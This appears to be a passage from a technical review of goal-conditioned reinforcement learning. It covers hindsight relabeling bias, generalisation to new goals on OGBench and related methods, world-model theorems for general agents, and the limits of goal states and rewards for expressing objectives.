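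That guarantee no longer holds when there are many goals. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* shows that copying relabeled episodes amounts to two steps. The first averages the agent's behaviour over all the goals it was pursuing, and the second favours the actions that more often led to the goal in question. The second step improves the policy, but the averaging can worsen it by more than the second step improves it.

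This can happen without any luck. Suppose a left turn leads to an orange square in three steps, while a right turn leads to a blue square and passes the orange one after twenty steps. A perfectly obedient agent receives the command "blue" 90 times and "orange" 10 times. All 100 episodes reach the orange square, and 90 of them begin with a right turn. If the program treats early and late arrivals alike, an agent that copies these episodes will turn right nine times out of ten when its goal is orange, even though it previously took the short route every time it was given that goal. In the paper's navigation test, one goal was also commanded nine times as often as the other, and imitation failed to find a near-optimal route to the rarer one.

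The paper's remedy is to learn how common each action is overall and correct for it. The median gain was only 3% on standard tasks, but it was 149% when the team skewed the mix of actions and 62% when it skewed the mix of goals. Standard tasks may therefore make pure imitation look better than it is, because their goals and actions are fairly evenly spread.

Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, study imitation in which the command also specifies how many steps the agent has. The agent therefore learns a three-step route to the orange square and a twenty-step one under different commands. They prove that repeated imitation of this kind finds the best policy in deterministic environments and, under some further conditions, comes close to it in nearly deterministic ones. In a more random environment, they found that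 a tiny change in the odds could change performance abruptly.

### Where luck matters little

The objection to HER itself is weak in a deterministic environment, because a gamble there either always works or never does, so one success proves that it works. Blier and Ollivier prove that HER is unbiased in such environments, provided that the agent can reach every goal from every starting state. The bit-flipping problem and the simulated Fetch tasks are deterministic, so hindsight bias doesn't undermine HER's best-known successes. But those successes aren't evidence that relabeling works well when outcomes depend on chance.

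A little randomness seems to do little harm. In another of Schramm and colleagues' tests, HER steered a simulated car well when its controls were slightly noisy, but increasingly overestimated its chances of success as the noise grew. Their experiments and those of Blier and Ollivier are good evidence that the bias is real, but weaker evidence of how much it harms performance in ordinary use, because several of the environments were designed to provoke it.

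Outside a simulator, luck also includes whatever the agent can't observe. Paster and colleagues give driving and conversation as examples of tasks that are random in this sense. A patch of ice is either there or not, but a robot that can't detect it needs luck to get across safely. Relabeling will still count each safe crossing as a success.

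## Does the competence reach goals that were never practised?

Suppose an office robot has practised driving to 200 spots on one floor, in a building where nothing depends on luck. A user might then ask it to go to a spot halfway between two of the 200, to travel from one end of the building to the other when it has made only short trips that together cover the distance, or to run an errand on a floor it has never visited. The evidence that competence carries over to new goals is good for the halfway spot, mixed but improving for the long trip, and thin for the unfamiliar floor.

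### Goals between the practised ones

The first encouraging results came from simple problems, such as the grid world of Schaul and colleagues and HER's bit-flipping task. Generalising to goals the agent never practised is harder when a goal combines many parts and the number of possible combinations becomes very large.

*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) is a set of tests that includes this case. It has 85 datasets from eight types of simulated environment. The agent learns offline, from a fixed set of recordings without rewards, and can't try anything out before the test. A goal is a complete state. Each task has five fixed pairs of start and goal, and the score is the average success rate.

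In the puzzle task, a robot arm presses buttons on a grid. Each press changes the colour of that button and its neighbours, and the goal is a particular pattern of colours. The recordings show only random presses. The best of the six methods that Park and colleagues tested succeeded in 95% of attempts on a 3 × 3 grid, which has 512 patterns. Its success rate fell to 26% on a 4 × 4 grid and 12% on a 4 × 6 grid, which has 16.8 million patterns. The larger grids are harder not only because the recordings miss more of the patterns, but also because some goals take over 20 presses.

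Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, report 87% on the 4 × 6 grid with a newer method, DCRL (Divide-and-Conquer RL). They trained the agent on a billion recorded steps, or about 60 for every possible pattern, so the recordings may well include many of the test patterns. The result is therefore strong evidence that one agent can handle millions of possible goals, but weaker evidence that it can reach patterns missing from the recordings.

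A high average can also hide trouble with individual goals. Åström, Topp and Malec (2025), in *Environment Agnostic Goal-Conditioning, A Study of Reward-Free Autonomous Learning*, trained agents that chose their own goals and never saw the environment's reward. The goals came from uniform sampling, from a preference for rarely visited areas, or from a preference for goals of intermediate difficulty. Nothing in the training made any goal more valuable than another. The team compared these agents with a standard DQN agent that trained on the environment's own reward, in three small environments:

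- In Cliff Walking, a grid with a cliff along one edge, the self-directed agents found the best route slightly sooner.
- In Frozen Lake, where the agent slips sideways two times out of three, most of them took two to three times as long to level off at a similar reward. Neither approach reached the best possible average.
- In a version of Mountain Car with one easy hill and one hard hill, the self-directed agents reached the hard hill sooner but only intermittently. The DQN agent reached it in two runs out of eight, and learned to do so more consistently in one of them.

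Reward-free training was therefore roughly as fast as training with a reward, at least on problems this small. Average success rose or held steady during training, but success at individual goals swung widely. Chance might explain some of this in Frozen Lake, but it can't explain the same swings in Mountain Car, which is deterministic. Åström and colleagues suspect forgetting or some other instability in training.

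Suppose an agent can reach eight goals out of ten on Monday and a different set of eight on Tuesday. Its success rate is 80% on both days, but it may reach the goal a particular user needs on Monday and fail on Tuesday. Developers could keep the Monday version if they knew which goal the user would want, but training for every goal is supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

### Long routes from short pieces

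OGBench uses mazes to test whether an agent can join stretches of recorded trips into a route that no single recording contains. Some datasets contain long trips between randomly chosen places. Others contain trips of at most four squares in the same mazes, and the agent has to join up to eight of them to reach a test goal.

The table gives the success rates, in percent, of three methods. HIQL uses one policy to choose intermediate goals and another to reach them. CRL is the contrastive method from the single-goal experiments, trained here on recordings. QRL learns a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, so a direct trip never counts as longer than a detour. The body moving through the maze is either a four-legged "ant", which has to learn to walk, or a simple point.

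| Maze | HIQL, long trips | HIQL, short trips | CRL, long trips | CRL, short trips | QRL, long trips | QRL, short trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium | 96 | 94 | 95 | 53 | 88 | 59 |
| Ant, large | 91 | 67 | 83 | 11 | 75 | 18 |
| Ant, giant | 65 | 2 | 16 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Point, giant | 46 | 0 | 27 | 0 | 68 | 50 |

HIQL joined short trips almost perfectly in the medium maze but hardly at all in the giant one. In the medium and large mazes, CRL's success fell more than HIQL's when the training data switched to short trips. Park and colleagues expected this, because CRL estimates where the recorded behaviour leads, while HIQL estimates the best that any combination of recorded moves could achieve. QRL, trained on short trips, got the point across the giant maze half the time but never got the ant across. So short trips can be joined even over that distance, and much of the ant's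 difficulty probably comes from controlling its legs.

Results on a third kind of dataset suggest that coverage is not enough. These datasets record an ant moving at random. They cover the maze widely but contain no purposeful trips, so they show very little about how to get from one place to another. HIQL's success with this data fell from 96% to 37% in the medium maze and from 91% to 4% in the large one.

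OGBench also has a maze that tests for the bias towards lucky outcomes. It is the same size as the large maze but contains teleporters that send the agent to one of three exits at random, one of them a dead end. HIQL was better than CRL at joining routes but more vulnerable to this bias. With long recorded trips, HIQL scored 91% in the ordinary large maze and 42% in the teleporter maze, while CRL fell from 83% to 53%.

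### Learning the short distances first

Later work has improved the joining considerably. Joining is difficult because an agent's estimate for a long trip depends on its estimates for shorter ones, so errors in the shorter estimates spread to the longer ones. A method that always picks the most promising option also tends to pick the ones it has overestimated.

DCRL therefore learns the short trips first. Jeon and Lee set the value of a trip of d steps to γ^d. If a recorded route from s to g passes through w, then

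V(s,g) = V(s,w) · V(w,g).

The program repeatedly halves a recording until only single steps remain. It trains first on the single steps, whose value is γ, and then on longer and longer pieces. With γ = 0.9, the value is 0.90 for one step, 0.81 for two, about 0.66 for four and about 0.43 for eight. Reaching a route of 1,024 steps takes only ten doublings, but it would take about a thousand corrections if each went back one step.

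This gives the agent the length of the recorded route, which may be indirect. A second training objective relabels steps with goals from the whole dataset and passes values between recordings, so that the agent can find shorter routes. DCRL averaged 68% across ten standard tasks, but only 39% without the repeated halving and 45% without the second objective. In the giant maze with a humanoid body, training on long pieces before short ones cut success from 93% to 18%.

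On five of OGBench's hardest tasks, DCRL averaged 64%, compared with 55% for SHARSA, the best earlier method. It scored 93% in the giant humanoid maze, where the previous best was 79%. Large datasets only partly explain such scores, since HIQL scored 12% in that maze in the original tests and only 25% with a billion recorded steps. *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) reports that its method had the best results of those it compared on the harder mazes with short recorded trips.

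Handling objects remains much more difficult. DCRL succeeded 37% of the time at arranging four cubes and 5% of the time with eight, while SHARSA, which sets intermediate goals, reached 74% and 15%. These tasks take fewer steps than the humanoid maze, so length can't be the whole problem. In CALVIN, a simulated kitchen-style workspace where a robot has to complete four tasks in a row, DCRL finished all four in 8% of attempts, compared with 3% for the best competing method. DCRL also assumes that every action has a predictable result, because multiplying values generally fails when results are partly random.

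### When short trips are enough in theory

Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, ask when an agent that has learned to reach nearby goals will also reach distant ones without further training. Their answer rests on a property they call planning invariance, which a policy has if it chooses the same action for a distant goal as for a suitable waypoint on the way. For example, someone leaving home for the airport by way of the station takes the same first step as someone going only to the station.

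Planning invariance alone proves little, since an agent that always turns left has it too. Myers and colleagues combine it with a quasimetric, a distance that obeys

d(s,g) ≤ d(s,w) + d(w,g)

but can differ in the two directions, as the effort of going up and down a hill does. They consider a policy that always takes the action that leaves the shortest remaining distance. Suppose this policy acts optimally whenever the goal is less than 10 steps away. For a goal 18 steps away, there is a waypoint about halfway, and the policy already knows the best action for that waypoint. By planning invariance, it takes the same action for the goal. It therefore acts optimally up to 20 steps, and by the same argument up to 40, then 80. Nine doublings cover more than 5,000 steps, enough for any route in OGBench's giant mazes.

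The proof requires short trips to be optimal everywhere, including around the distant goal. Myers and colleagues explicitly exclude states the agent has never encountered. The theorem therefore covers new pairs of familiar places, such as the trip across the office building, but not trips to the unvisited floor.

They also report experiments in which quasimetric methods extend to longer distances. QRL is one such method, and its OGBench results fit the theory reasonably well. It was the only one of the six original methods to cross the giant maze after training on short recorded trips, but it did so only when the agent's body was a point. An ant that stumbles on short trips doesn't meet the theorem's condition, and its mistakes accumulate over a long trip.

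### Deeper networks

Small networks may cause some failures that look like limits of goal-conditioned training. Most reinforcement learning research uses networks of about two to five layers. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained contrastive agents with up to 1,024 layers, without rewards or demonstrations. They scored each agent by how many of 1,000 steps it spent near its goal.

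Networks of up to 64 layers scored two to five times as high as four-layer networks on robot-arm tasks, over 20 times as high in some long mazes and over 50 times as high on tasks with a humanoid body. The largest ratios partly reflect how badly the four-layer networks did, since a humanoid controlled by one fell over or threw itself at the target.

Performance often jumped at a particular network depth. The humanoid learned to walk upright at 16 layers. In a maze with a wall in the way, it collapsed at 64 layers, but at 256 it folded forward and vaulted over the wall. Widening the network helped less. In the humanoid task, going from four layers to eight improved performance more than making a four-layer network eight times as wide.

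Wang and colleagues found that the deep contrastive agents beat every alternative, including two methods that used HER, on eight of ten tasks. These scores measure how well agents reach goals in the environments where they trained, so they are more direct evidence of a wider range of skills than of transfer to new goals. But they make it risky to conclude from a small network's failure that practice on achieved goals can't produce a given skill.

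### Goals outside the practised range

A goal can be unfamiliar because it requires two skills that the agent has only seen separately. OGBench has a soccer task in which an ant must walk to a ball and dribble it to a target. One set of recordings shows the whole task, and another shows either walking without the ball or dribbling with the ball already close. In an open arena, HIQL's success rate fell from 58% with the complete recordings to 15% with the separated ones, and another method's fell from 50% to 2%. Plain behaviour cloning rose from 5% to 24%, so the separated recordings weren't simply worse.

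The goals in the drawing task are further from the training data. The agent learns from recordings of random scribbles with simulated sand, fire and other materials, then has to draw orderly, symmetrical pictures. HIQL, generally the strongest of the original methods, was relatively weak here. Park and colleagues suspect that it had trouble compressing such varied pictures into useful intermediate goals.

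The few direct tests outside the practised range have mixed results. RIG's pushing agent trained with two pucks and did just as well with one or none, but having fewer pucks made the task simpler. Schaul and colleagues' agent did poorly in the one room of its maze where it had practised no goals, even though it had visited that room, which an office robot on an unfamiliar floor would not have done.

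### Chasing goals that can't be reached

An agent that sets its own goals may aim outside the range it practised, at a goal it cannot reach. In Cliff Walking, 10 of the 48 squares are cliff, and stepping onto one sends the agent back to the start. Sampling goals uniformly from all 48 squares therefore wastes about a fifth of the practice goals, and even a perfect agent can reach only 38 of them, or 79%. The waste is small here, but it would not be in a space of images.

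Measuring progress doesn't always reveal the problem. The ice in Frozen Lake is slippery, so even the best policy can't reach some squares every time. A rule that picks goals of intermediate difficulty can keep choosing some of these squares after the agent has learned the best policy for them, because the agent's success rate is still close to the rule's target. Åström and colleagues found that this rule did worse than the others on Frozen Lake.

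Generated goals can also mislead an agent after training, if it uses them to plan. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025) examines agents that generate intermediate states and head for them. Most of these agents treated every state they generated as reachable. Some of the states could never be reached, like a corridor that doesn't exist in the office robot's building. Others were only temporarily unreachable, like a room behind a locked door.

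Relabeling can make this worse, because the agent has reached every relabeled goal. An agent that trains only on such goals has no examples of impossible ones, so its estimates for impossible goals can be anything. Zhao adds a separate evaluator that learns to identify infeasible targets so that the agent can reject them. This significantly improved several kinds of planning agents.

MEGA and SUN both avoid practice goals that the agent seems unlikely to reach. All such filters depend on learned estimates, which are least reliable for goals far from anything in the training data. To the agent, a new goal can therefore look much like an impossible one. A strict filter prevents wasted practice but may also stop the agent from expanding the range of goals it can reach.

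### What a general agent must know

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) assume that an agent already succeeds at a wide range of goals, and prove that it must have learned a world model. This is an estimate of P(s′|s,a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. With accurate estimates, a planner could in principle work out a good policy for any well-defined objective, including one that nobody had practised.

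Their goals can be more complicated than a single state. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as "go to the kitchen, then return to the charger", or a choice between several sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. A bounded goal-conditioned agent is one that satisfies

P(success) ≥ (1 − δ) · (best possible P(success))

for every goal up to depth n. The number δ is the agent's failure rate relative to the best possible agent. If the best agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this one must succeed at least 72% of the time.

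Suppose the office robot has to push a stiff door that opens with probability 0.7. An observer who doesn't know this probability can find it out by giving the robot an either-or goal with ten pushes. The robot succeeds if it turns left first and the door opens at most r times, or if it turns right first and the door opens more than r times. Its first turn shows which outcome it treats as more likely.

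| r | Chance of at most r openings | Chance of more than r openings | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Right |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Left |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left |

An optimal robot switches at r = 7, so the observer can estimate the probability as about 7 in 10 without ever seeing the door. A less reliable robot might switch a little too early or too late. More pushes make the estimate more precise. Richens and colleagues prove that for any depth n above 1, the error in the estimate of a probability P is at most

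√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error bound is the square root of 0.5/90, or about 0.075, so the observer's estimate must lie between 0.425 and 0.575. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 would need goals of depth 901 to give the same guarantee.

The guarantee is much less useful for rare events. With the same n and δ, an event with a probability of 0.001 has an error bound of about 0.005, nearly five times the probability. An agent can therefore meet the definition without having learned anything about a rare hazard.

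The proof needs only a small family of either-or goals to estimate one probability, so competence at a fairly simple set of tasks can imply knowledge useful for many others. Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. The average error of the recovered model still fell at about the rate the theorem would suggest as the agents became able to handle deeper goals.

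The theorem shows that an outside program can extract this information from the agent's choices. It doesn't show that the agent uses the information to plan, or that it would perform well if a user gave it a different kind of goal.

### Why the theorem doesn't cover agents that reach single states

HER, RIG and Skew-Fit train agents to reach one state at a time, which is a goal of depth one. At that depth (n = 1), the formula for the theorem's error bound divides by zero, so the theorem places no limit on the error and doesn't show that an agent trained only to reach single states has a world model.

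Richens and colleagues prove the stronger result that an agent can be optimal for every goal it must achieve with its next action while its choices reveal nothing definite about the probabilities. It may choose the left door over the right as the better bet without having an estimate of the odds for either. That proof doesn't cover the ordinary case, in which an agent can take many steps to reach a state, so neither theorem settles whether HER's agents need a world model.

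Success at single states proves little in this setting. The theorem assumes a finite environment in which every state is reachable from every other, and it sets no time limit, so an agent that wandered at random forever would eventually reach any state a user named. It would count as optimal for all of those goals without knowing anything about the environment or even reading the command. Practical methods reward speed, which rules out aimless wandering, but the theorem doesn't establish how much an agent must know to be fast.

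*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random. The failure rate now has to be below one half, because otherwise an agent could toss a coin over every either-or goal and succeed at least half as often as the best agent, and its choices would reveal nothing. The bound is also looser, rising from 0.075 to about 0.12 in the example with P = 0.5, depth 101 and a failure rate of 0.1.

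Another extension needs only goals with two alternatives, whereas the original proof used goals with many. For example, the robot might choose between "the door opens on the next push" and "the door stays shut for three pushes in a row". If an optimal robot chooses the first, then P is at least (1 − P)³, so P must be at least about 0.32. For agents that don't choose at random, a series of such comparisons narrows the estimate of P faster than the original method does as the goals get deeper.

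Cifuentes also proves that the result for randomising agents holds when the agent can't fully observe its surroundings, even if every state looks the same to it. The goals still refer to the true states, so the agent has to know the odds to make the right first move. After that, it can wander at random and may succeed without noticing. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, the agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying environment. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long might also make the result false. HER's usual reward includes such a penalty.

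## Can any objective be stated as an outcome to reach?

Even if a household robot can bring about any scene its owner shows it in a photograph, the owner may still want things that no photograph can specify. Pong and colleagues acknowledge in the introduction to Skew-Fit that a wide range of tasks, but not all, amount to reaching a goal state.

### What a target state leaves out

A single target state can't express the goal of keeping something true. A robot told to "keep the fridge shut today" can't complete the task by reaching a particular state. Its owner could set a target state in which the fridge is shut and reward the robot for staying there, but the robot would then have to keep everything else in that state unchanged too, including its own position.

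An outcome to reach also can't specify what to avoid on the way. If the owner wants the robot to bring coffee to the study without passing through the room where the baby is asleep, the final scene is the same whether the robot goes through that room or around it.

Trade-offs are hard to state as a target because a target fixes the result in advance. An owner who wants the floor reasonably clean without much noise is asking the robot to weigh dirt against noise, and may not know beforehand how clean the floor should end up.

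Finally, a target state includes details that are irrelevant to the goal. A photograph of a mug on a shelf also shows the curtains and the robot's arm, but the robot's owner cares only about the mug.

Designers can sometimes avoid these limits by adding variables to the state. If a variable records whether the robot has entered the baby's room, the two coffee routes end in different states. But someone has to think of that variable before training starts.

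### Ten goals and a million policies

Even a small world with 10 states and 4 actions has far more policies than single-state goals. A deterministic stationary policy picks one fixed action for each state, so there are 4^10 = 1,048,576 such policies but only 10 such goals. An agent that follows one of these policies for each goal can therefore behave in at most 10 ways. No command will make it follow any of the other policies, however well it was trained.

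This doesn't prove that anyone would want the missing policies. Most of them serve no sensible purpose. Many send the robot round in circles, and many differ only in what the robot would do in rooms it never enters. The count shows that the list of commands is short, but we need examples like the baby's room to show that the list leaves out something people want.

Rewards can specify far more policies. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that a reward can make any policy the best one by giving +1 for the action that policy would take and −1 for any other. This works for all 1,048,576 policies. But to write such a reward, the owner must already know the right action in every state, which is what the robot was supposed to work out.

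### Saying which details matter

Vélez García and colleagues deal with irrelevant detail by splitting the goal in two. A reference state g gives the desired values. A query q, which is a list of ones and zeros, marks the variables that have to match. A state s′ counts as a success if

(1/k) · Σ qᵢ (s′ᵢ − gᵢ)² ≤ ε,

where k is the number of marked variables and ε is a tolerance.

Goal-Set Hindsight Relabeling (GS-HER) relies on the fact that a robot that has reached a state has also reached every set of states that contains it. One cube task describes the state with 28 variables, and a query marks the ones that must match the goal. A single achieved state therefore satisfies 2^28 − 1 different queries, or about 268 million. For each stored step, the program picks a reference state in the usual way and draws a random query. It then replaces the unmarked variables in the goal input with learned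 placeholders and recomputes the reward. To relabel correctly, it needs only the values of the marked variables, which the recording already contains.

GS-HER averaged 55% on OGBench's object tasks, close to the 60.6% scored by robots trained only on the variables that the official test checks. Those robots had the advantage of knowing the task in advance. Individual results differed much more than the averages. On one two-cube task, GS-HER scored 55% with one learning algorithm, while training on the official variables scored 28%. With another algorithm, GS-HER scored 32% and training on the official variables scored 88%.

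GS-HER made almost no difference in mazes where the state is just a position and there is almost nothing to ignore. In a maze for a four-legged robot, success fell from 82% to 54% with one algorithm and from 61% to 30% with another, even though GS-HER should have helped there because the pose of the legs is irrelevant to the goal. Vélez García and colleagues warn that training on many kinds of query at once may cause interference.

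They also tested one trained model on several queries and compared it with a model trained on full-state goals:

| What had to match | Full-state goals (%) | GS-HER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cube's position | 93 | 100 |
| Cube's position in the air | 65 | 99 |
| Gripper's position | 78 | 98 |
| Cube's rotation | 58 | 57 |
| Cube's position and rotation | 52 | 29 |

A user of GS-HER can state all five goals precisely, but the last row shows that stating a goal precisely doesn't make the robot good at reaching it.

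A query can only specify particular values, so it can specify one place for the mug and leave everything else open, but it can't express "on either shelf" or "anywhere except the rug". In the test of several queries, a run also counted as a success as soon as the marked variables matched, even if the cube moved away afterwards. GS-HER therefore addresses indifference to detail but not the other three problems.

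### Sequences and rules

Temporal logic can handle two of those three. It is a formal language for saying how conditions should hold over time, and Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, list it among the ways to specify tasks for reinforcement learning agents. Its basic operators include "eventually", "always" and "until", so an owner could write:

- always (fridge shut)
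- (robot outside the baby's room) until (coffee in the study)
- eventually (robot in the kitchen, and after that eventually at the charger)

The last of these is an ordered sequence, like the deeper goals in the world-model theorem of Richens and colleagues. The ten-state world has 9,864,100 ordered lists of different states, more than the number of stationary policies. Sequences can outnumber these policies because carrying out a sequence takes memory, which a stationary policy lacks. Suppose a robot in the hall has been told to visit the kitchen and then the charger. It should head for the kitchen if it hasn't been there yet and for the charger if it has, but a policy that depends only on the robot's current location and the command can't distinguish the two cases. Designers therefore give the agent a record of its progress. One such record is a reward machine, a small diagram of stages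 in which what earns a reward changes as the agent completes each one.

Relabeling with such goals requires the whole episode, because the final state isn't enough to show whether the robot succeeded. The program has to check every relevant condition at every step. Suppose a robot meant to take coffee to the study leaves it in the bedroom instead, and never enters the baby's room. If the program tracked the robot's location throughout, the recording shows that the robot can get coffee to the bedroom while avoiding the baby's room. If the tracking has a gap of even a few seconds, the robot could have entered the baby's room during it. The length of the recording also limits what it can show. A half-hour recording of a shut fridge shows only that the fridge stayed shut for that half hour.

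A temporal-logic goal of this basic kind is either satisfied or not. It can forbid noise after nine o'clock, but it can't specify how much extra dirt is acceptable in exchange for ten minutes less noise.

### Goals in words

Ordinary language can express all of these wishes, including vague ones such as "clean up a bit, but don't make a racket". But a success measure has to determine whether the robot carried out the request, and a formula that compares 28 variables can't do that. Abel, Dabney and colleagues note that a reward may fail to convey a task stated in words because language and reward describe the world at very different levels of abstraction.

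Relabeling with language requires a true description of what happened, such as the one a second model supplied in the robot experiments of Xu and colleagues. The description must also cover whatever later commands will mention. Suppose a robot spills coffee on its way to the study, and the model describing the trip is given only the final image. It could write "Took the cup to the study," which is accurate, or "Took the coffee to the study without spilling any," which is just as plausible from the image but false. Relabeling with the second description would teach the robot that a trip with a spill satisfies a command not to spill.

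### Any reward, given after training

Another approach lets the user supply a reward function after training. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022) compare methods for doing this in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* They point out that agents trained to reach goal states can't accept dense rewards, which score every state instead of marking one as the target.

All of these methods separate what will happen from how much anyone likes it. For a given policy, let M(s,a,s′) be the expected number of future visits to state s′ after action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The value of that action for any reward r on states is then

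Q(s,a) = Σ M(s,a,s′) · r(s′).

Suppose the robot has two routes to the study. One crosses a pale rug and arrives on the second step, while the other goes around the rug and arrives on the third. The robot then stays in the study, where it receives a reward of 1 per step. The discount factor is 0.9.

| Route | Discounted visits to the rug | Discounted visits to the study | Value if the rug costs 0.5 | Value if the rug costs 2 |
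|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the rug | 1 | 9 | 8.5 | 7 |
| Round the rug | 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 |

The agent can use the same predictions for both owners without retraining. It takes the short route for an owner who minds the rug a little and the long route for one who minds it a lot.

A real robot has far too many states and policies for such a table. Successor features shorten it by describing each state with a list of d features and predicting the discounted total of each feature. The method can then find the best policy for any reward that is a weighted sum of the features. The choice of features therefore limits which goals the owner can set. If the features are the coordinates x and y, every weighted sum is highest at an edge of the room, so the owner can't ask for a spot in the middle. But on a circle, a sine and a cosine are enough to reach every position, however many there are.

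Forward-backward representations learn the features as well. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, introduced them. The method trains two networks so that

M(s,a,s′) ≈ F(s,a,z) · B(s′) · ρ(s′),

where ρ(s′) is how common s′ is in the training data and z is a list of d numbers that selects a policy. When a user supplies a reward, the program computes z as the average of r(s)·B(s) over stored states. The agent then picks the action with the highest F(s,a,z)·z, which is the estimated value of that action for that reward. To reach a single state g, the program sets z = B(g), so ordinary state goals are a special case.

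Training needs no rewards, and therefore no relabeling in the usual sense. Afterwards, the program must know the reward for a sample of stored states, which may not include rare events. If the sample contains no broken vase, a penalty for breaking vases doesn't change the average, and the robot behaves as if there were no penalty.

Touati, Rapin and Ollivier tested 11 methods on 13 tasks, such as reaching points in a maze and making simulated bodies walk, run or flip. For the tasks outside the maze, the agent was given the rewards for 10,000 stored states. The forward-backward method averaged 81% of the score of an ordinary algorithm trained separately for each task on the same data, and the best version of successor features averaged 74%. These are good results for agents that were given their tasks only after training, though all the environments were deterministic and the tasks fairly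 simple.

### How much "any reward" covers

Touati and Ollivier proved that the agent's policies are optimal for every reward if training is perfect. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) showed in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that perfect training requires the lists of numbers to have at least as many entries as there are state-action pairs. The ten-state world has only 40 pairs, but a robot with continuous movements has infinitely many. With shorter lists, there are always some rewards for which the estimated values are wrong by an arbitrarily large amount.

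This is a worst case. A wrong value changes the robot's behaviour only if it changes which action ranks highest, and the rewards that produce wrong values may be ones nobody would ask for. The circle example shows how much a short list can cover when the goals have a simple structure.

Zheng and colleagues also note that training may not converge, because the predictions and the policies depend on each other. Their simpler version predicts the future only for the behaviour in the recorded data, then improves on that behaviour once for each reward. It scored 24% higher on average across ten test domains.

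Another limit is that the user must know the reward. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) notes that the framework doesn't allow for uncertainty about the reward. An owner who isn't sure how much the rug matters has to pick a number, and the robot acts on that number without trying to find out more.

### Humanoids that take rewards

Walking robots are a harder test because they mostly fall over when they explore at random. Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, report that forward-backward training tends to collapse to a few poor policies when the lists are short and the data cover too little. They therefore added a second objective that keeps the agent's movements close to recorded human movements. The resulting model controls a simulated humanoid, and users can give it a pose,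 a movement to copy or a reward.

*BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) applied the approach to a physical Unitree G1 robot. Its operators wrote rewards for walking speed, wrist height and pelvis height, and the robot walked, raised its arms, sat or crouched accordingly. Adding two rewards together made it walk backwards with its arms up.

Rewards were still the least reliable way to direct the model. Li and colleagues compared it in simulation with an idealised version that had full information about the robot's state and no random variation in the physics. The deployable model was about 2% worse at copying movements and 11% worse at reaching poses, but 26% worse at maximising rewards. They attribute the gap on rewards partly to rewards that leave little room for error, and suspect that the step that turns a reward into z also contributes. With the reward for standing still, a few runs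 did very badly, possibly because the program had drawn an unhelpful sample of stored states.

"Any reward" is also limited to rewards defined on what the model represents. *BeJEPA* (2026) points out that BFM-Zero's learned goals leave out the robot's position in the world and the direction it faces, so an owner can ask the robot to crouch but not to crouch beside the sink. *BeJEPA* adds both. According to *P-BFM* (2026), the earlier models also lack any perception of terrain. *I-BFM* (2026) extends the approach to objects, so that rewards given after training can make a humanoid carry, push or kick things. Each extension required new training, so rewards, like state goals, are flexible only within a range the designers chose beforehand.

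### Can reward express every purpose?

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward, received over time. If it is true, an agent good enough at maximising whatever reward it is given could pursue any purpose.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues found tasks that can't be expressed with Markov rewards, which depend only on the current step. Suppose a robot must turn the same way at two junctions, either both left or both right. For both routes to be optimal, left and right must be equally good at each junction. That makes left-then-right optimal too, even though the robot was supposed to turn the same way both times.

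The general pattern follows from a result in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024). A reward can mark one or more actions as best in each state, and every policy that sticks to the marked actions is then optimal. With four actions there are 15 ways to mark a state, so in the ten-state world a reward can single out 15^10, or about 577 billion, sets of acceptable policies. But there are 2^1,048,576 − 1 possible sets, a number with over 315,000 digits. Most of those sets are pointless, as are most of the million policies. Still, when Abel, Dabney and colleagues drew random sets in small worlds, they found some that no reward could express under nearly all the conditions they tried. They also provide an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists.

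In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) reply by identifying which goals a reward can capture. They treat a goal as a preference between possible histories, including gambles over histories, and prove that a Markov reward exists exactly when the preference satisfies five axioms. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility: the preference must rank every pair, contain no cycles, stay the same when the same alternative is mixed into both options, and treat any middle option as equal to some gamble between a better one and a worse one. The fifth says that adding the same first step to two futures may shrink the gap between them but can't reverse their order.

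The junction task violates the fifth axiom because the owner prefers a left turn after a left and a right turn after a right. If the state includes the previous turn, a reward can favour repeating it. The counterexample therefore shows that the robot needs a memory, but it gives little reason to doubt that a reward can express the owner's preference.

Strict limits on averages are more difficult to state as an outcome to reach. Suppose a robot should clean as many rooms as possible while using at most 10 units of energy a day on average. Plan A cleans 5 rooms a day with 10 units, and plan B cleans 8 rooms with 16. The owner prefers A because B exceeds the limit. If a coin toss decides each morning whether the robot carries out its plan or stays idle, plan A averages 2.5 rooms and 5 units, and plan B averages 4 rooms and 8 units. Both plans now meet the limit, so the owner prefers B. Adding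 the same chance of an idle day to both plans reverses the preference, which violates the axioms. Bowling and colleagues conclude that such objectives don't always count as goals in their sense. Someone who has to stay within an energy budget may reasonably think that this is a flaw in the definition.

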